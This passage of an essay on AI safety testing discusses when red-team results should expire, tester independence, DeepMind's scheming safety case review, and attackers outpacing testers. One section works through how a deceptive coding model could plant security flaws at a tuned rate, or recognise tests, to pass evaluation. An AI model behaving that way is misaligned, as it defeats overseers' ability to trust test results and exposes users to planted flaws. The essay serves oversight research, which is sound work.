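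Still, writing the calculation down is useful because it shows critics which estimate the decision depends on. They couldn't tell that just from knowing that experts spent 40 days on a jailbreak.

### When a result should lapse

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want the assumptions behind every finding to be listed, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They propose combining regular in-depth reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which covers groups of AI agents, likewise requires new certification whenever the model, its instructions, its resources or the rules it works under change.

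The owner makes most of those changes and knows about them. A result should also lapse when attackers gain something the testers didn't have, such as a much stronger open model or a newly published universal jailbreak. Some of these gains stay secret, so a result needs an expiry date as well. If the testers' advantage was a leading closed model, the result should expire within a few months, before the public can download an equally good one.

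The developer's own progress can also undermine a result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below a warning level, models built before the next regular test would too. The reviewers objected that DeepMind was actively trying to improve some of the abilities involved. They wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

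Keeping a safety case current takes a lot of work. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the obstacles include too much incoming evidence and a lack of common standards. But a safety case that nobody updates becomes "shelf-ware", a term from 2008 that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) borrows.

### Who chooses and pays the testers

OpenAI's own staff tested gpt-oss, and OpenAI decided whether their result was good enough. Nothing in the published account suggests they held back, but testers who work for a developer may not want to delay a launch. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, replacing those who do much worse than the rest, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. These terms would give testers a reason to find problems, though the developer would still choose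 whom to hire and what they may attack.

Outside testing is often optional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to have outsiders evaluate a model "when available and feasible" if the company thinks a release needs deeper testing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want rules that stop companies from seeking out a friendly auditor, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

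The DeepMind review shows what outsiders can contribute even with little access. DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight would stop a less stealthy one. The six reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. Although the outage was an accident, it is a good counterexample to DeepMind's claim because it caused severe harm without any concealment.

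### When the model recognises the test

A capable and independent tester can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this. Their software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding model that might try to plant security flaws, and a company that releases it only if it passes 1,000 tests. If the model couldn't distinguish tests from real use and planted flaws in a random 1% of tasks, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing. Its best strategy in the paper's simplest case would be to plant a flaw in about one task in 1,000, which would give it a 37% chance of passing and, if released, lead to about ten flaws in its next 10,000 tasks. If it could always recognise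 a test, it could pass every time, and more tests wouldn't help. These are simplified models, but the paper also cites real cases of models correctly recognising that they were being tested.

### No tester may be strong enough

Engineers can add a safety margin to a building because they know roughly what load to expect, but testers of AI models can't estimate the strength of attackers who will use methods nobody has invented yet. HAWK's reviewers were weaker than the next attacker even though they had the full design and years to study it.

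The problem is worst for open models. OpenAI's imagined attacker had millions of dollars and the company's best training methods of 2025, far more than the expected attacker had at the time. As training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to match that imagined attacker. The larger gpt-oss model has had more than three million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues, and OpenAI can't recall those copies.
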